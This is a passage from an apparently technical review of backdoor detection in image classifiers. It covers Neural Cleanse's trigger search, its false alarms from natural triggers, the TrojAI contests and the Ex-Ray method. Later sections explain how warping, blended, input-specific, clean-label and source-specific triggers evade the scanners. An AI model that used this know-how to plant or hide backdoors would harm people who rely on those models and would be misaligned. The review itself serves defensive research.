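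Guo and colleagues also measured how well the recovered triggers matched the planted ones. Precision is the share of the recovered mask that lies on the planted trigger, and recall is the share of the planted trigger that the recovered mask covers. Averaged over the 20 traffic-sign models, Neural Cleanse had 60% precision and 43% recall. On ImageNet, it had 56% precision but only 4% recall. Their method, which adds further penalties to the search, had 92% precision and 52% recall on traffic signs, and 82% precision and 33% recall on ImageNet.

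The search looks for the smallest trigger that works, so it can have low recall even when it succeeds. For the 100 by 100 square in the top left corner of the ImageNet photographs, it returned a mask of about 380 pixels, all inside the planted square. In three other ImageNet models, though, the recovered trigger did not overlap the planted one.

Precision and recall also give the size of each recovered mask. Multiplying recall by the size of the planted trigger gives the number of overlapping pixels, and dividing that number by precision gives the size of the mask. The table shows the results for the white squares on traffic signs.

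| Planted square | Planted pixels | Recovered pixels, top left corner | Recovered pixels, bottom right corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 36 | 49 | 145 |
| 8 by 8 | 64 | 79 | 64 |
| 10 by 10 | 100 | 72 | 79 |
| 12 by 12 | 144 | 100 | 112 |
| 14 by 14 | 196 | 98 | 138 |

In three of these ten models, the recovered trigger is larger than the planted one. For the 6 by 6 square in the bottom right corner, the recovered trigger is four times as large. If the planted trigger worked well enough to pass the search's success test, the search missed a much smaller solution. All ten recovered masks are also well above the sample model's cutoff of 38, so these labels would not have been flagged under that cutoff.

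These sizes may be somewhat too high. The published shares mostly correspond to whole numbers of pixels, which suggests that Guo and colleagues rounded the masks before scoring them. If so, a faint pixel with a mask value of 0.1 might count as a full pixel, whereas Neural Cleanse would count it as a tenth of one.

On ImageNet, the difficulty seems instead to have been telling target labels from uninfected ones. For square triggers, the search recovered masks far smaller than the planted patches, so it did find compact triggers for the target labels. But Guo and colleagues show that it also found dense, compact triggers for uninfected labels.

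They also planted two triggers for a single label. On both datasets, Neural Cleanse found one trigger, but after they unlearned it, a second scan failed to find the other. By contrast, Wang and colleagues succeeded with nine squares.

### Deeper networks

Qiu and colleagues kept the patch at 3.5% of the image, well within the limits Wang and colleagues had reported, and varied the network. They trained a clean and a backdoored version of each of four large networks on CIFAR-10 and on traffic-sign images.

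| Network | Layers | CIFAR-10, backdoored | CIFAR-10, clean | Traffic signs, backdoored | Traffic signs, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | flagged | passed | flagged | flagged |
| ResNet101 | 101 | passed | passed | flagged | flagged |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | passed | passed | passed | passed |

Neural Cleanse flagged three of the eight backdoored models and two of the eight clean ones, which is little better than chance. It classified both the clean and the backdoored model correctly only for VGG19 on CIFAR-10. The anomaly indices of clean and backdoored models also became more similar as the networks got deeper.

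Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that more complex networks did not prevent detection. Their deeper networks were a ten-layer convolutional network for traffic signs and the 50-layer ResNet50 for ImageNet. Both teams could be right if the search only starts to fail between 50 and 100 layers. But Guo and colleagues tested one backdoored model with each deeper network, and Qiu and colleagues trained one pair of models for each combination of network and dataset, so chance may explain much of the difference.

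### Why the results disagree

The traffic-sign results conflict most directly. Wang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both planted white squares of similar sizes in the bottom right corner and used networks with six convolutional layers. Wang and colleagues reported reliable detection up to 14 by 14 pixels, but Guo and colleagues found that the method often failed within the same range. Neither patch size nor network depth can explain the difference in results.

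Poor tuning is a likely cause. A badly chosen learning rate, number of steps or initial weight on trigger size can stop the search before it has shrunk the trigger. The code's developers have seen incorrect settings lead to poor detection in several cases. Recovered triggers larger than the planted ones would fit this explanation, since they are a sign that the search was unfinished or stuck.

Guo and colleagues tried four initial weights, each a hundred times smaller than the one before, on a traffic-sign model with an 8 by 8 square trigger, and the results barely changed. The initial weight is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but other settings could be. Qiu and colleagues used the original code, but that doesn't rule out those settings either, because settings that suit a network with six convolutional layers may not suit one with 152.

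The teams also summarised their results differently. In their size experiment, Wang and colleagues averaged the anomaly index over ten rounds for each patch size. An average above 2 can include individual scans below 2, which miss the backdoor. Guo and colleagues judged each model separately, so their results include every miss.

Each team also had an interest in the outcome. Wang and colleagues were presenting Neural Cleanse, and Guo and colleagues its replacement. Researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than a competitor's. Qiu and colleagues had no rival scanner to promote, but they were looking for cases where existing scanners fail. They still judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three defences they examined.

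Even if tuning explains most of the failures, sensitivity to tuning is a serious weakness in practice. A user scanning an unknown model has no planted trigger to compare with, so they can't tell whether a large recovered trigger means the label is clean or the search failed. They could check their settings by training a model of the same kind with a known patch and scanning it. If the trigger recovered for the target label is larger than the patch, the settings are unsuitable. But this requires training data and computing power, which people who download ready-made models often lack.

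### Results from the TrojAI contests

The TrojAI contests avoided some of these problems. The organisers kept the test models secret, and the teams submitted scanners that ran on the organisers' computers. Each scanner estimated the probability that each model contained a backdoor.

Reese and colleagues report the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the reported AUC of trigger-inversion methods in the image-classification rounds.

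| Round | Purdue and UMass | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

The best teams' AUC stayed around 0.9 over the first four rounds, which means that about one in ten pairs of a clean and a backdoored model was still ranked in the wrong order. Scores varied widely between teams in the same round. In February 2021, three teams used trigger inversion on the same models and scored from 0.61 to 0.93, so the results depend heavily on how a team carries out the search and interprets what it finds.

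These scores are for methods other than Neural Cleanse. The Purdue team developed K-Arm and added a check to reduce false alarms. SRI's method, TopoTrigger, favours triggers made of few connected pieces and produces several different candidates for each model. It passes the candidates' shape, colour and success rate to a second neural network, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. Reese and colleagues report that its accuracy rises by 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of these training models. Neural Cleanse does not train on such models, and in Shen and colleagues' tests it classified only 72% of the first contest's models correctly.

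The contests were also harder in some ways than the original experiments. Their triggers included polygons of various shapes and photo filters that change the whole image, and some backdoors worked only on images with certain labels.

AUC measures only how well a scanner ranks models, so the contests also used cross-entropy, which measures how good its probabilities are and heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a scanner that gives every model a probability of 50% scores 0.69. In the first four rounds, the Purdue team scored between 0.30 and 0.34. In August 2020 the Indiana team's scanner had an AUC of 0.71, which is better than guessing, but its cross-entropy was 6.19 because it often gave the wrong verdict a probability near 100%.

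## False alarms from natural triggers in clean models

Some false alarms are chance results of testing many labels. Others occur because a small pattern can make a clean model classify images as one label. In these cases, the search finds a trigger that works but that nobody planted.

### Why clean models have small triggers

A classifier learns the features that set labels apart, so a patch full of strong features for one label can outweigh the rest of the picture. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, stamped a 25 by 25 pixel patch resembling the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird, in the corner of hummingbird photographs, and a public ImageNet model labelled 78% of them as juncos. In clean CIFAR-10 models, they recovered a trigger for "deer" that resembles antlers and one for "dog" with dog-like features. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally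 Trained Deep Learning Models*, show a much larger trigger whose left half resembles part of an airplane, also from a clean model.

Small triggers also exist between labels whose images look nearly alike. The second TrojAI contest used synthetic traffic signs, and one clean model's classes included two blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. The scanners ABS and Neural Cleanse both wrongly flagged this model as backdoored. The trigger that ABS recovered looked like the target sign's symbol. Any model that can tell these two signs apart has to respond to the symbol, so better training would not remove this trigger.

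A third cause is a shortcut in the training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grass because its training photographs nearly always show them together. A trigger that exploits such a shortcut need not look like the target class.

The scanner's limit on trigger size and the number of clean images it is given affect how many natural triggers it finds. The polygon triggers planted in the second contest covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues raised ABS's size limit to 3,200 pixels to catch them all, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. The fourth contest supplied only two to five clean images, down from 10 to 20 in earlier contests, so ABS easily found patterns that happened to work on all of them.

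### Natural backdoors in 56 downloaded models

To see how common natural triggers are, Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models: 20 for ImageNet, 20 for CIFAR-10, 14 for text and two for analysing program code. They looked for the kinds of trigger used in 20 known backdoor attacks and found at least one natural backdoor in every model.

They define a natural backdoor as a weakness in a normally trained model that someone can exploit with a fixed change to the input. After the change, a person still sees the original class, but the model outputs another. In symbols, an accurate model f has a backdoor to label y if there is a trigger function g such that

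E[ℓ(f(g(x)), y)] ≤ τ and Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β

The first condition requires a low average loss for the target label on triggered images, so the model must assign that label to most of them. The second limits the size of the change, as a proxy for the human judgement, which no scanner can compute. The function h maps images into the space where the change is measured, and Φ is a distance in that space. For patches, this distance is the number of changed pixels.

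The definition leaves τ open, and Tao and colleagues set no minimum success rate for image models. They count a natural trigger as valid if it is no larger than the planted trigger of the same kind, and they report how often it works. For text models, the triggers had at most ten words and succeeded more than 80% of the time. On the 20 CIFAR-10 models, patches that had to work on images of any label succeeded on an average of 88% of test images, ranging from 76% to 96%. Photo filters averaged 68%, though one model's filter succeeded on only 30%. Image warping averaged 32%, which Tao and colleagues take to mean that no natural backdoors of that kind exist. These averages use each model's best result among five or six randomly chosen target labels.

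None of these patches reached the 99% success rate that Neural Cleanse requires, although Neural Cleanse measures that rate on the images used in its search. It would probably have had to enlarge many of the patches to reach the threshold, and larger triggers are less likely to cause a false alarm. The definition is also loose enough to include some other triggers, such as those that replace half the picture with material from another class. These succeed almost every time, but it is doubtful that a person would still see only the original class.

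Natural triggers can be smaller than planted ones. In a clean ImageNet model from the official PyTorch collection, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels caused 94% of 50,000 validation images to be classified under one label. The planted patch used for comparison was about 48 by 48 pixels and came from a different model. Tao and colleagues originally reported that natural triggers were smaller in many cases, but the 2024 version of their study no longer lists this finding. The study's rule for valid triggers also favours smaller natural triggers, because it excludes any that are larger than their planted counterparts.

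Their detectors found 315 natural backdoors. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53, and a search without a mask, developed by the same group, found 65. These three scanners found only patches, whereas the 315 also include filters, faint patterns across the whole image and triggers that cover half of it. The totals therefore reflect how many kinds of trigger each scanner covers, and are weak evidence of which one is best at finding patches.

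### How much the dataset explains

Tao and colleagues identify the training dataset as the main cause of natural triggers. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models with different architectures, then tried them on five other models that had little in common with the first three except their training images. Most of the triggers succeeded on more than 70% of images, where random guessing would give 10%.

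In the 2024 version, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues trained three models, each on a random 80% of the training data. The triggers they recovered all consisted mainly of blue pixels, and each worked on 81–96% of images when applied to the other two models. This is a fairly easy test, since any two of the samples share about four fifths of their images.

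Natural triggers also depend on the network's architecture. Triggers found on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, rarely worked on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small tiles. But one trigger found on the transformer succeeded on 80% of images there and on 72% with ResNet-50. The transformer's trigger showed features of the target class, while ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. Some natural triggers seem to reflect what the target class looks like, while others seem to reflect how one type of network processes images.

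Changing the training settings weakened the triggers without removing them. Smaller training batches, for example, reduced the triggers' success by about 20 percentage points, but the triggers still worked on roughly half the images or more. Strong adversarial training did push the patch trigger for an ImageNet model above the size limit, but that model's accuracy was only 56%, compared with 76% for an ordinary one.

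### What the TrojAI test team found

Reese and colleagues looked for natural vulnerabilities by taking each team's best detector and picking out the clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified as backdoored. Across the first 12 contests, which included text models, they found 126 candidates among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%.

They then looked for settings that distinguished the candidates from random sets of clean models of the same size. In the fourth contest, the only setting that stood out was the strength of adversarial training, which was higher among the candidates. In the fifth, half the candidates were trained on the same dataset, out of 11. No pattern held in every contest.

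The result for adversarial training is puzzling because the organisers had introduced the training to suppress natural triggers. According to Liu and colleagues, ABS did raise fewer false alarms in the third contest, the first to use adversarial training, than in the second. Reese and colleagues do not identify the cause. They also could not show from their analysis that natural triggers caused the errors, because they had used those errors to choose the candidates.

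In a second experiment, the team searched for triggers directly. For each model in the eleventh contest, they optimised patches to make the model misclassify traffic signs in a consistent way. They tried patches of three sizes, either on the sign or in the background, and repeated each attack from five random starting points. The small patches on the sign covered 5–15% of it, much like the polygons the organisers had planted in the backdoored models.

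Large patches worked on most images in both clean and backdoored models. Small patches on the sign had very high success rates only in some backdoored models, and many of those patches were rediscoveries of the planted backdoor. When the source label had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches that worked on more than 80% of images led to that trigger's target label. After the team removed patches that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models looked similar, and no small patch on the sign worked on more than 80% of images. (The sentence reporting this seems to be missing a "not", but the surrounding results make the meaning fairly clear.) The planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time.

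The patch's content also mattered. Black squares and random noise had no effect in the background and worked less well than optimised patches on the sign. Simply covering part of the sign therefore can't explain most of these vulnerabilities.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the contest's scores. But the eleventh contest was unlikely to show such an effect, since only one of its 108 clean models was a candidate. Reese and colleagues also did not check whether the clean models with the most effective patches were the ones that detectors wrongly flagged.

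They propose a way to make that comparison. For each label, they measure how much the model's error rate changes with a property of the image that should not matter, such as cloud cover or time of day, and divide the change by its standard error. The largest value is the model's vulnerability score. In a trial on satellite images, the error rate for military facilities differed by 14 standard errors between pictures taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and those taken at other times. They chose the time window with the largest difference, so this figure is inflated. They leave the comparison with detectors' false positives to future work, so it is still unknown whether natural vulnerabilities predict false positives.

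### Ex-Ray: comparing the trigger with the class difference

Ex-Ray, the method of Liu and colleagues, checks triggers that another scanner has recovered. Suppose a trigger makes the model classify images of a source label V as a target label T. Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural if it works by imitating the features that normally distinguish T from V, and as planted if it relies on other features.

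The comparison takes place at a layer inside the network. Let g(x) be the layer's output for image x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns that output into a label. A mask M gives every neuron in the layer a value between 0 and 1, which sets how much of its activity to exchange between two images. For an image v of label V and an image t of label T, the mask must satisfy two conditions:

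h((1 − M) · g(v) + M · g(t)) = T

h((1 − M) · g(t) + M · g(v)) = V

In words, exchanging the selected activity must turn each image's label into the other's. Exchanging everything would always work, so Ex-Ray starts with a mask of ones and uses gradient descent to find the smallest mask that still meets both conditions. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds a mask M₁ for clean images of V and clean images of T. This captures the ordinary difference between the two labels.
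2. It finds a mask M₂ for clean images of V and the same images with the recovered trigger. This captures what the trigger changes.
3. It measures the overlap by taking the smaller of the two mask values at each neuron and adding these up. If the total is more than a fraction β of the smaller mask's sum, the trigger is natural.
4. If the overlap is too small, it tries each mask in the other's place. If both still exchange the labels on more than 80% of images in each direction, the trigger also counts as natural.

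For example, an invented layer might have five neurons, with M₁ equal to (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If M₂ is (0, 0, 1, 0.2, 0.6), the overlap is 1.6 and the smaller mask's sum is 1.8, so the ratio is 0.89. If M₂ is (1, 0, 0.2, 1, 0), the overlap is 0.2 and the smaller sum is 2, so the ratio is 0.1. With β set to 0.8, the first trigger is natural, and the second is natural only if it passes the fourth step. A model counts as clean if all its recovered triggers are natural.

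The condition has to hold in both directions because a trigger can work by suppressing features of V rather than adding features of T. In one clean model, the trigger looked like the target sign's symbol, but masks found in a single direction shared just one neuron, while masks found using both directions overlapped heavily.

Liu and colleagues tested Ex-Ray with Neural Cleanse on clean models and models with polygon triggers from the second TrojAI contest:

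| | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged, out of 276 | 180 | 127 |
| Clean models flagged, out of 552 | 332 | 73 |
| Share of flagged models with a planted backdoor | 35% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 48.3% | 73.2% |

(The paper's table lists 252 backdoored models, but its accuracy figures fit 276, the number it gives for this contest elsewhere. Its running text has slightly different accuracies, 44.7% and 70.8%.)

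Adding Ex-Ray to Neural Cleanse raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, but 67% of the models were clean, so calling every model clean would have been 67% accurate. Most of the gain came from removing false alarms, and Ex-Ray also missed 53 backdoors that Neural Cleanse had caught. Ex-Ray worked better with ABS, where it cut false alarms on the same models from 218 to 19, while correct detections fell from 254 to 198.

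Ex-Ray misses a planted trigger when it resembles a real difference between the labels. In one backdoored model, the source and target signs differed mainly in having red or white borders, and the planted trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified it as natural. Ex-Ray makes the opposite error, leaving a false alarm in place, when two signs are so similar that almost any small disturbance changes the model's prediction from one to the other, because the recovered trigger may not resemble the difference between them.

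An attacker can also try to cause this confusion. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored model to respond to triggered images with activity similar to that for real target images. At a high setting, Ex-Ray with ABS still caught the model but wrongly flagged 13 of 20 clean ones. The attack also reduced the backdoored model's accuracy from 89% to 82%. More fundamentally, Ex-Ray compares features, which don't show whether an attacker planted them. If an attacker trained a bird classifier with a junco's beak as the trigger, Ex-Ray would have little basis for distinguishing the planted trigger from the natural one.

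### Error or warning?

Liu and colleagues count flagging a clean model as an error. They compare backdoor scanners to virus scanners, which are useful only if they rarely raise false warnings, and argue that nobody should blame a model's creators for triggers they could not avoid. Users should also treat the two kinds of model differently, discarding a sabotaged model but using a naturally vulnerable one with care.

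Another reason to distinguish natural triggers from injected ones is that models with each kind respond differently to repair. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models to resist their recovered triggers. The average trigger size rose from 19 to 97 in the backdoored models but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy. The sizes were close before repair, so size alone would have been a poor way to identify the backdoored models.

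Wang and colleagues treat additional flags as useful warnings about labels that are easy to attack. Tao and colleagues go further, comparing these weaknesses to security holes in software, which matter whether a saboteur or a careless programmer created them. An attacker who has a copy of the model and a few images can run the same search as the scanner and use any trigger it finds.

That argument is strongest for public models, which anyone can search for natural triggers. An attacker without a copy of the model would need a trigger that transfers from a similar one. Someone who planted a backdoor already knows the trigger and could choose one that suits their purpose, such as an inconspicuous sticker, whereas a natural trigger's appearance depends on the model.

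The choice between these views greatly changes the false positive rate. The table shows Neural Cleanse's 512 flags from the second TrojAI contest, counted under three rules. The middle row is based on Ex-Ray's judgement of which triggers are natural, and on the assumption that the clean models Neural Cleanse did not flag had no natural triggers.

| What counts as a correct flag | Correct flags | False positive rate |
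|---|---|---|
| A planted backdoor | 180 (35%) | 332 of 552 (60%) |
| A planted backdoor or a natural trigger | 439 (86%) | 73 of 293 (25%) |
| Any small trigger that works | 512 (100%) | 0% |

The more generous rules also turn some correct passes into misses. The mask-free search found 65 natural backdoors in the downloaded models, so if the 24 that Neural Cleanse found count as successes, it missed most of the others, including many of the patches. All 56 clean models had a natural backdoor, so if those count as real backdoors, there are no true negatives and the false positive rate is undefined.

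Neural Cleanse is also poorly designed for finding vulnerable labels in general, because it flags a label only if its trigger is unusually small compared with the others. If every label has an equally tiny trigger, the model passes even though an attacker could exploit any label.

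## Attacks whose triggers are not small, fixed and universal

Neural Cleanse can flag a clean model because of a natural trigger, and it is likely to miss a backdoor when its search can't produce the attacker's trigger. The method assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern that works on images of every other label. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) equates the search with looking for the smallest adversarial patch, a sticker-like pattern that fools a model on any image. It argues that such a search can't, by construction, find physical triggers, such as a real pair of glasses, or semantic triggers, which are features of the scene itself, such as a car of a certain colour.

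A trigger can also cover the whole image, change every image differently, or work only on images of certain labels, and one label can have several triggers. These variations interfere with different parts of the method, and some hide a backdoor much better than others. Qiu and colleagues note that attacks designed to defeat detectors generally succeed.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

A blended trigger is a faint picture that covers the whole photograph. At 10% opacity, every mask value is 0.1, so the trigger size on a 32 by 32 pixel image is 1,024 × 0.1 = 102.4. That is more than six times the size of an opaque 4 by 4 patch, which is 16, even though a person might notice the patch first. On a 224 by 224 photograph, the same blend has a size of about 5,018, compared with 576 for the square that Wang and colleagues planted in their PubFig model.

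The planted trigger still sets an upper limit on the size for the target label, but a limit of 102.4 is too high to make the label stand out. In Tao and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 model, a trigger that works from all labels needs a size of at least 65 to 92, depending on the target, so an infected label with a trigger of size 100 could easily look ordinary. Qiu and colleagues write that a transparent trigger over the whole image trivially defeats Neural Cleanse and many other defences, although they did not test one.

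How well a blended trigger evades detection also depends on what the model has learned. If a small part of the overlaid picture is enough to activate the backdoor, the search can discard the rest, as it did with the large squares in the face models.

Other dense triggers add or subtract a small amount at each pixel. A mask can imitate this by mixing in a little white to brighten a pixel, or a little black to darken it. Shifting a mid-grey pixel by 3 of the 255 brightness levels takes a mask value of 3/127.5, or about 0.024. Doing this at all 1,024 pixels gives a trigger size of about 24, while a shift of 10 levels gives about 80. The imitation is rough, because the same mask value brightens a dark pixel more than a light one. Still, these sizes suggest that a very faint dense trigger should be easy to flag on small images, but a somewhat stronger one should not.

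Two teams have tested chessboard patterns on CIFAR-10, and their results fit this estimate. Yang and colleagues used a pattern with a strength of 3 levels in the same 2025 study that measured false alarms in clean models, and Neural Cleanse named the right target label in all 50 scans. In *Checkerboard*, a different team, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), brightened and darkened alternate pixels by 10 levels. Their model had an anomaly index of 0.96, far below the threshold of 2. On 100 ImageNet labels, with a strength of 16 levels, which corresponds to a mask of about 6,300, the index was 1.12. They explain the low values by the penalty on the mask, which favours sparse, localised triggers, whereas theirs is faint and covers the whole image.

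The two experiments differ in the strength of the pattern, and the 2026 attack is also a clean-label attack. Attackers usually relabel the images they poison, which somebody checking the data could notice. A clean-label attacker instead adds the trigger only to images that already have the target label. This makes the backdoor harder to plant, because the model can predict each poisoned image's label from its content and is less likely to learn the trigger.

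Yang, Huang and colleagues poisoned only 20 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The trigger worked on 95.72% of test images in the CIFAR-10 model and 83.76% in the ImageNet model. Both figures are below the 99% that the search normally requires, so the smallest trigger that meets this threshold could be even larger than the planted one. The 3-level chessboard trigger exceeded the threshold, working on 99.94% of CIFAR-10 images.

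The ImageNet score of 1.12 is surprisingly low for any model with 100 labels. If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, the smallest of 100 would typically score about 2.5, even without a backdoor. If 1.12 is the score of the label with the smallest trigger, as is usual, a long tail of large triggers probably widened the MAD, which would have made a compact patch hard to detect too.

Clean-label poisoning alone doesn't prevent Neural Cleanse from finding a backdoor. Model scanners don't use the training labels, and if a clean-label attack planted a small patch that worked on all images, the search would be well suited to finding it. But several clean-label attacks spread a faint pattern over the whole image, such as the regular ripple used by SIG, an older attack.

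### Triggers that differ from image to image

The stamping formula puts the same colours in the same places on every image. Nguyen and Tran's attack in *WaNet* (2021) instead warps each image slightly, and the model learns to respond to the warping.

Suppose the bend shifts the content around one pixel one step to the right. If a dark object on a bright background lies just to the left of that pixel, the pixel turns from bright to dark. If the object is bright and the background dark, the pixel turns from dark to bright. In the middle of a clear sky, nothing changes. No single colour in the pattern can reproduce all three results.

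A planted warp therefore has no mask and no trigger size, so the inequality that keeps the target label's trigger small no longer gives an upper bound. The label may be as hard to reach with a fixed patch as it was before the attack. Nguyen and Tran ran Neural Cleanse on their models backdoored with warps, and it did not flag them on any dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their anomaly indices were even lower than those of clean models. Nguyen and Tran attribute this to warping being a different mechanism from patch blending.

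An earlier attack by the same two researchers, *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), gives every image its own trigger. A second neural network, called a generator, produces a mask and a pattern for each image. On every dataset they tried, the backdoored model assigned the target label to nearly all images that carried their own trigger, but it correctly classified images that carried another image's trigger. Neural Cleanse failed to detect these models.

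Each of these triggers fits the stamping formula and could be small. The search would find any one of them if it worked on a single image, but it must find one trigger that flips 99% of a set of images. Smoothing an image or reducing its number of colours may defeat the attack by destroying the trigger.

A scan can still detect a backdoor of this kind, because the search only needs to find some small fixed pattern that has the same effect inside the network as the attacker's trigger. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse named the right target label in 26% of scans of models with warping triggers and 44% of scans of models with image-specific triggers. It also flagged at least one label in 28% of scans of clean models. If those false alarms were spread randomly over the ten labels, they would hit the right one in only about 3% of scans, so chance can't explain these detections.

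### Results by attack and dataset

Yang and colleagues provide the broadest comparison under a single protocol. For each attack and dataset, they trained ten backdoored models with random target labels and scanned them the same way as their clean models, giving Neural Cleanse ten clean images per label. They counted a scan as successful only if it both detected the backdoor and identified the target label.

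The table covers backdoors that work on images from all other labels, and it includes two further attacks, Bpp and the label-consistent attack. Bpp reduces the number of colour levels in an image and hides the loss with dithering, a fine scatter of pixels. The label-consistent attack is a clean-label attack that makes the poisoned images hard to classify by their ordinary content.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet (40 labels) |
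|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch, 3 by 3 pixels (5 by 5 on TinyImageNet) | 90% | 72% | 100% |
| Patch of 3 by 3 pixels at 20% opacity | 82% | 54% | 86% |
| One brightened pixel (four on TinyImageNet) | 100% | 72% | 76% |
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 100% | 90% | 74% |
| Warping | 26% | 72% | 38% |
| Image-specific | 44% | 10% | 0% |
| Bpp | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Label-consistent | 0% | 42% | attack did not work |
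| *Clean models passed* | *72%* | *62%* | *10%* |

A small mask can reproduce the first four triggers, at least roughly, and Neural Cleanse found their target labels in 54–100% of scans. For the other four, the rate was at most 44%, with two exceptions, both on traffic signs. Detection therefore seems to depend more on how well a mask can imitate the trigger than on how much of the image the trigger covers. For example, the chessboard changes the whole image, yet Neural Cleanse found its target label more often than the opaque patch's on two of the three datasets.

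Warping was one of the exceptions, with a detection rate of 72% on traffic signs. This may be partly because GTSRB photographs are cropped and aligned, so the rim of the sign is in nearly the same place every time. A given warp then changes similar pixels in a similar way across many images, and a fixed mask could imitate some of that change. CIFAR-10 lacks this regularity because its animals and vehicles appear in many different positions. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why WaNet's own models passed on every dataset.

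Detection rates vary most for Bpp, from 0% on CIFAR-10 to 100% on traffic signs. The strength of the attack doesn't explain the gap, because the trigger worked on 99.6% of CIFAR-10 images but only 81% of traffic signs. The network architecture doesn't explain it either, since Yang and colleagues used the same one for Bpp on all three datasets. Two detectors with quite different searches showed the same pattern. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis's pairwise method from 2019 found the target in 92% of scans on traffic signs and 10% on CIFAR-10, and a later detector that needs no clean images had rates of 100% and 0%. The traffic-sign models apparently learned this backdoor in a way that made the target label stand out by almost any measure.

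On TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse found the opaque patch's target in every scan, whereas a random flag would hit the right label only once in 40 times. But it also flagged clean models in 90% of scans. A flag is therefore very weak evidence that someone tampered with a model, although if someone did, the flagged label is a good place to look.

The size of the planted trigger can't explain some of the misses. A 3 by 3 patch at 20% opacity has a mask size of 1.8, and brightening one mid-grey pixel by 75 levels, as Yang and colleagues did, takes a mask of about 0.6. Ordinary labels usually need triggers many times larger. Nearly half the scans on traffic signs still missed the faint patch, which worked on 98% of images there. The search probably got stuck before finding the patch, or the outlier test failed to separate the labels afterwards.

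Low poisoning rates made all these backdoors harder to find. Yang and colleagues poisoned as few images as they could while keeping attack success near 90%, so the rate ranged from 0.1% to 10% depending on the attack and the dataset. When they raised the rate to 10% on CIFAR-10, the detector that needs no clean images found Bpp in 66% of scans instead of none, and the label-consistent attack in 78% instead of 30%. Neural Cleanse might also improve at higher rates. Because the rates varied, a difference between two cells in the table may come from the poisoning rate rather than the images.

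### Backdoors that work only from certain labels

A source-specific trigger works only on images from one or a few labels. The basic scan can miss such a trigger even if it is small, fixed and opaque, because the scan measures how hard it is to move images from the furthest source label to the target label.

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor in the CIFAR-10 model so that a 3 by 3 patch makes it classify cats, and only cats, as dogs. The distance from cats to dogs falls from 32 to at most 9. The distance from cars to dogs stays at 78, so a trigger that works from all labels must still be at least that large.

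To find backdoors that work only on images from one source label, Wang and colleagues suggested scanning every pair of source and target labels. For each pair, the search uses only clean images of the source label and looks for the smallest trigger that moves them to the target. The outlier test then compares trigger sizes across pairs instead of across labels. They planted a backdoor for one pair of digits in an MNIST model, which has 90 pairs. The pairwise scan found the backdoor, and their repair methods removed it. They tested only this one backdoor, so the result shows that pairwise scanning can work but gives little idea of how often it does.

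The running time grows with the square of the number of labels, because a model with N labels has N(N − 1) pairs to search. That is N − 1 times as many searches as the ordinary scan needs. For YouTube Face, with 1,283 labels, that is 1,644,806 searches. If each takes 14.6 seconds, as a search for one label did, the scan needs about 278 days on one graphics card, compared with 5.2 hours for the ordinary scan. At nine minutes per search, the 999,000 pairs of a full ImageNet model would take about 17 years.

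Wang and colleagues say a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra computation from a factor of N to a factor of log N. If they mean the base-2 logarithm, the YouTube Face scan would take a little over two days. They left the details and evaluation to future work, and it isn't obvious how the algorithm would succeed. The natural approach is to search for triggers from half the source labels at once, then from half of the suspicious half, and so on. But a group that contains the attacker's source label also contains many others, and the one furthest from the target label keeps the trigger large. A small trigger would appear only once the group had shrunk to a few labels, so until then trigger size wouldn't show which half to search. K-Arm instead spends most of its time on the pairs whose triggers keep shrinking.

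Pairs also make a worse control group than labels because some classes are naturally close to each other. This is why Xiang and colleagues' outlier test on pairs flagged all their clean CIFAR-10 models. Comparing more pairs makes a false alarm more likely too. If the trigger sizes for 90 ordinary pairs were independent and normally distributed, at least one pair would have an anomaly index above 2 on the low side 87% of the time.

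Fortunately for defenders, a trigger that an attacker plants for one source label often spills over to others. Yang and colleagues measured this by stamping the trigger on images of labels that the attacker had not chosen as sources and counting how many went to the target anyway. They compared ordinary source-specific backdoors with a stricter kind, which the attacker trains to leave those images alone. These are the results for the opaque patch, scanned with the ordinary version of Neural Cleanse:

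| Dataset | Source labels | Spillover, ordinary | Target found, ordinary | Spillover, strict | Target found, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 54% | 94% | 25% | 48% |
| GTSRB | 7 | 99% | 90% | 7% | 44% |
| TinyImageNet | 7 | 90% | 100% | 34% | 84% |

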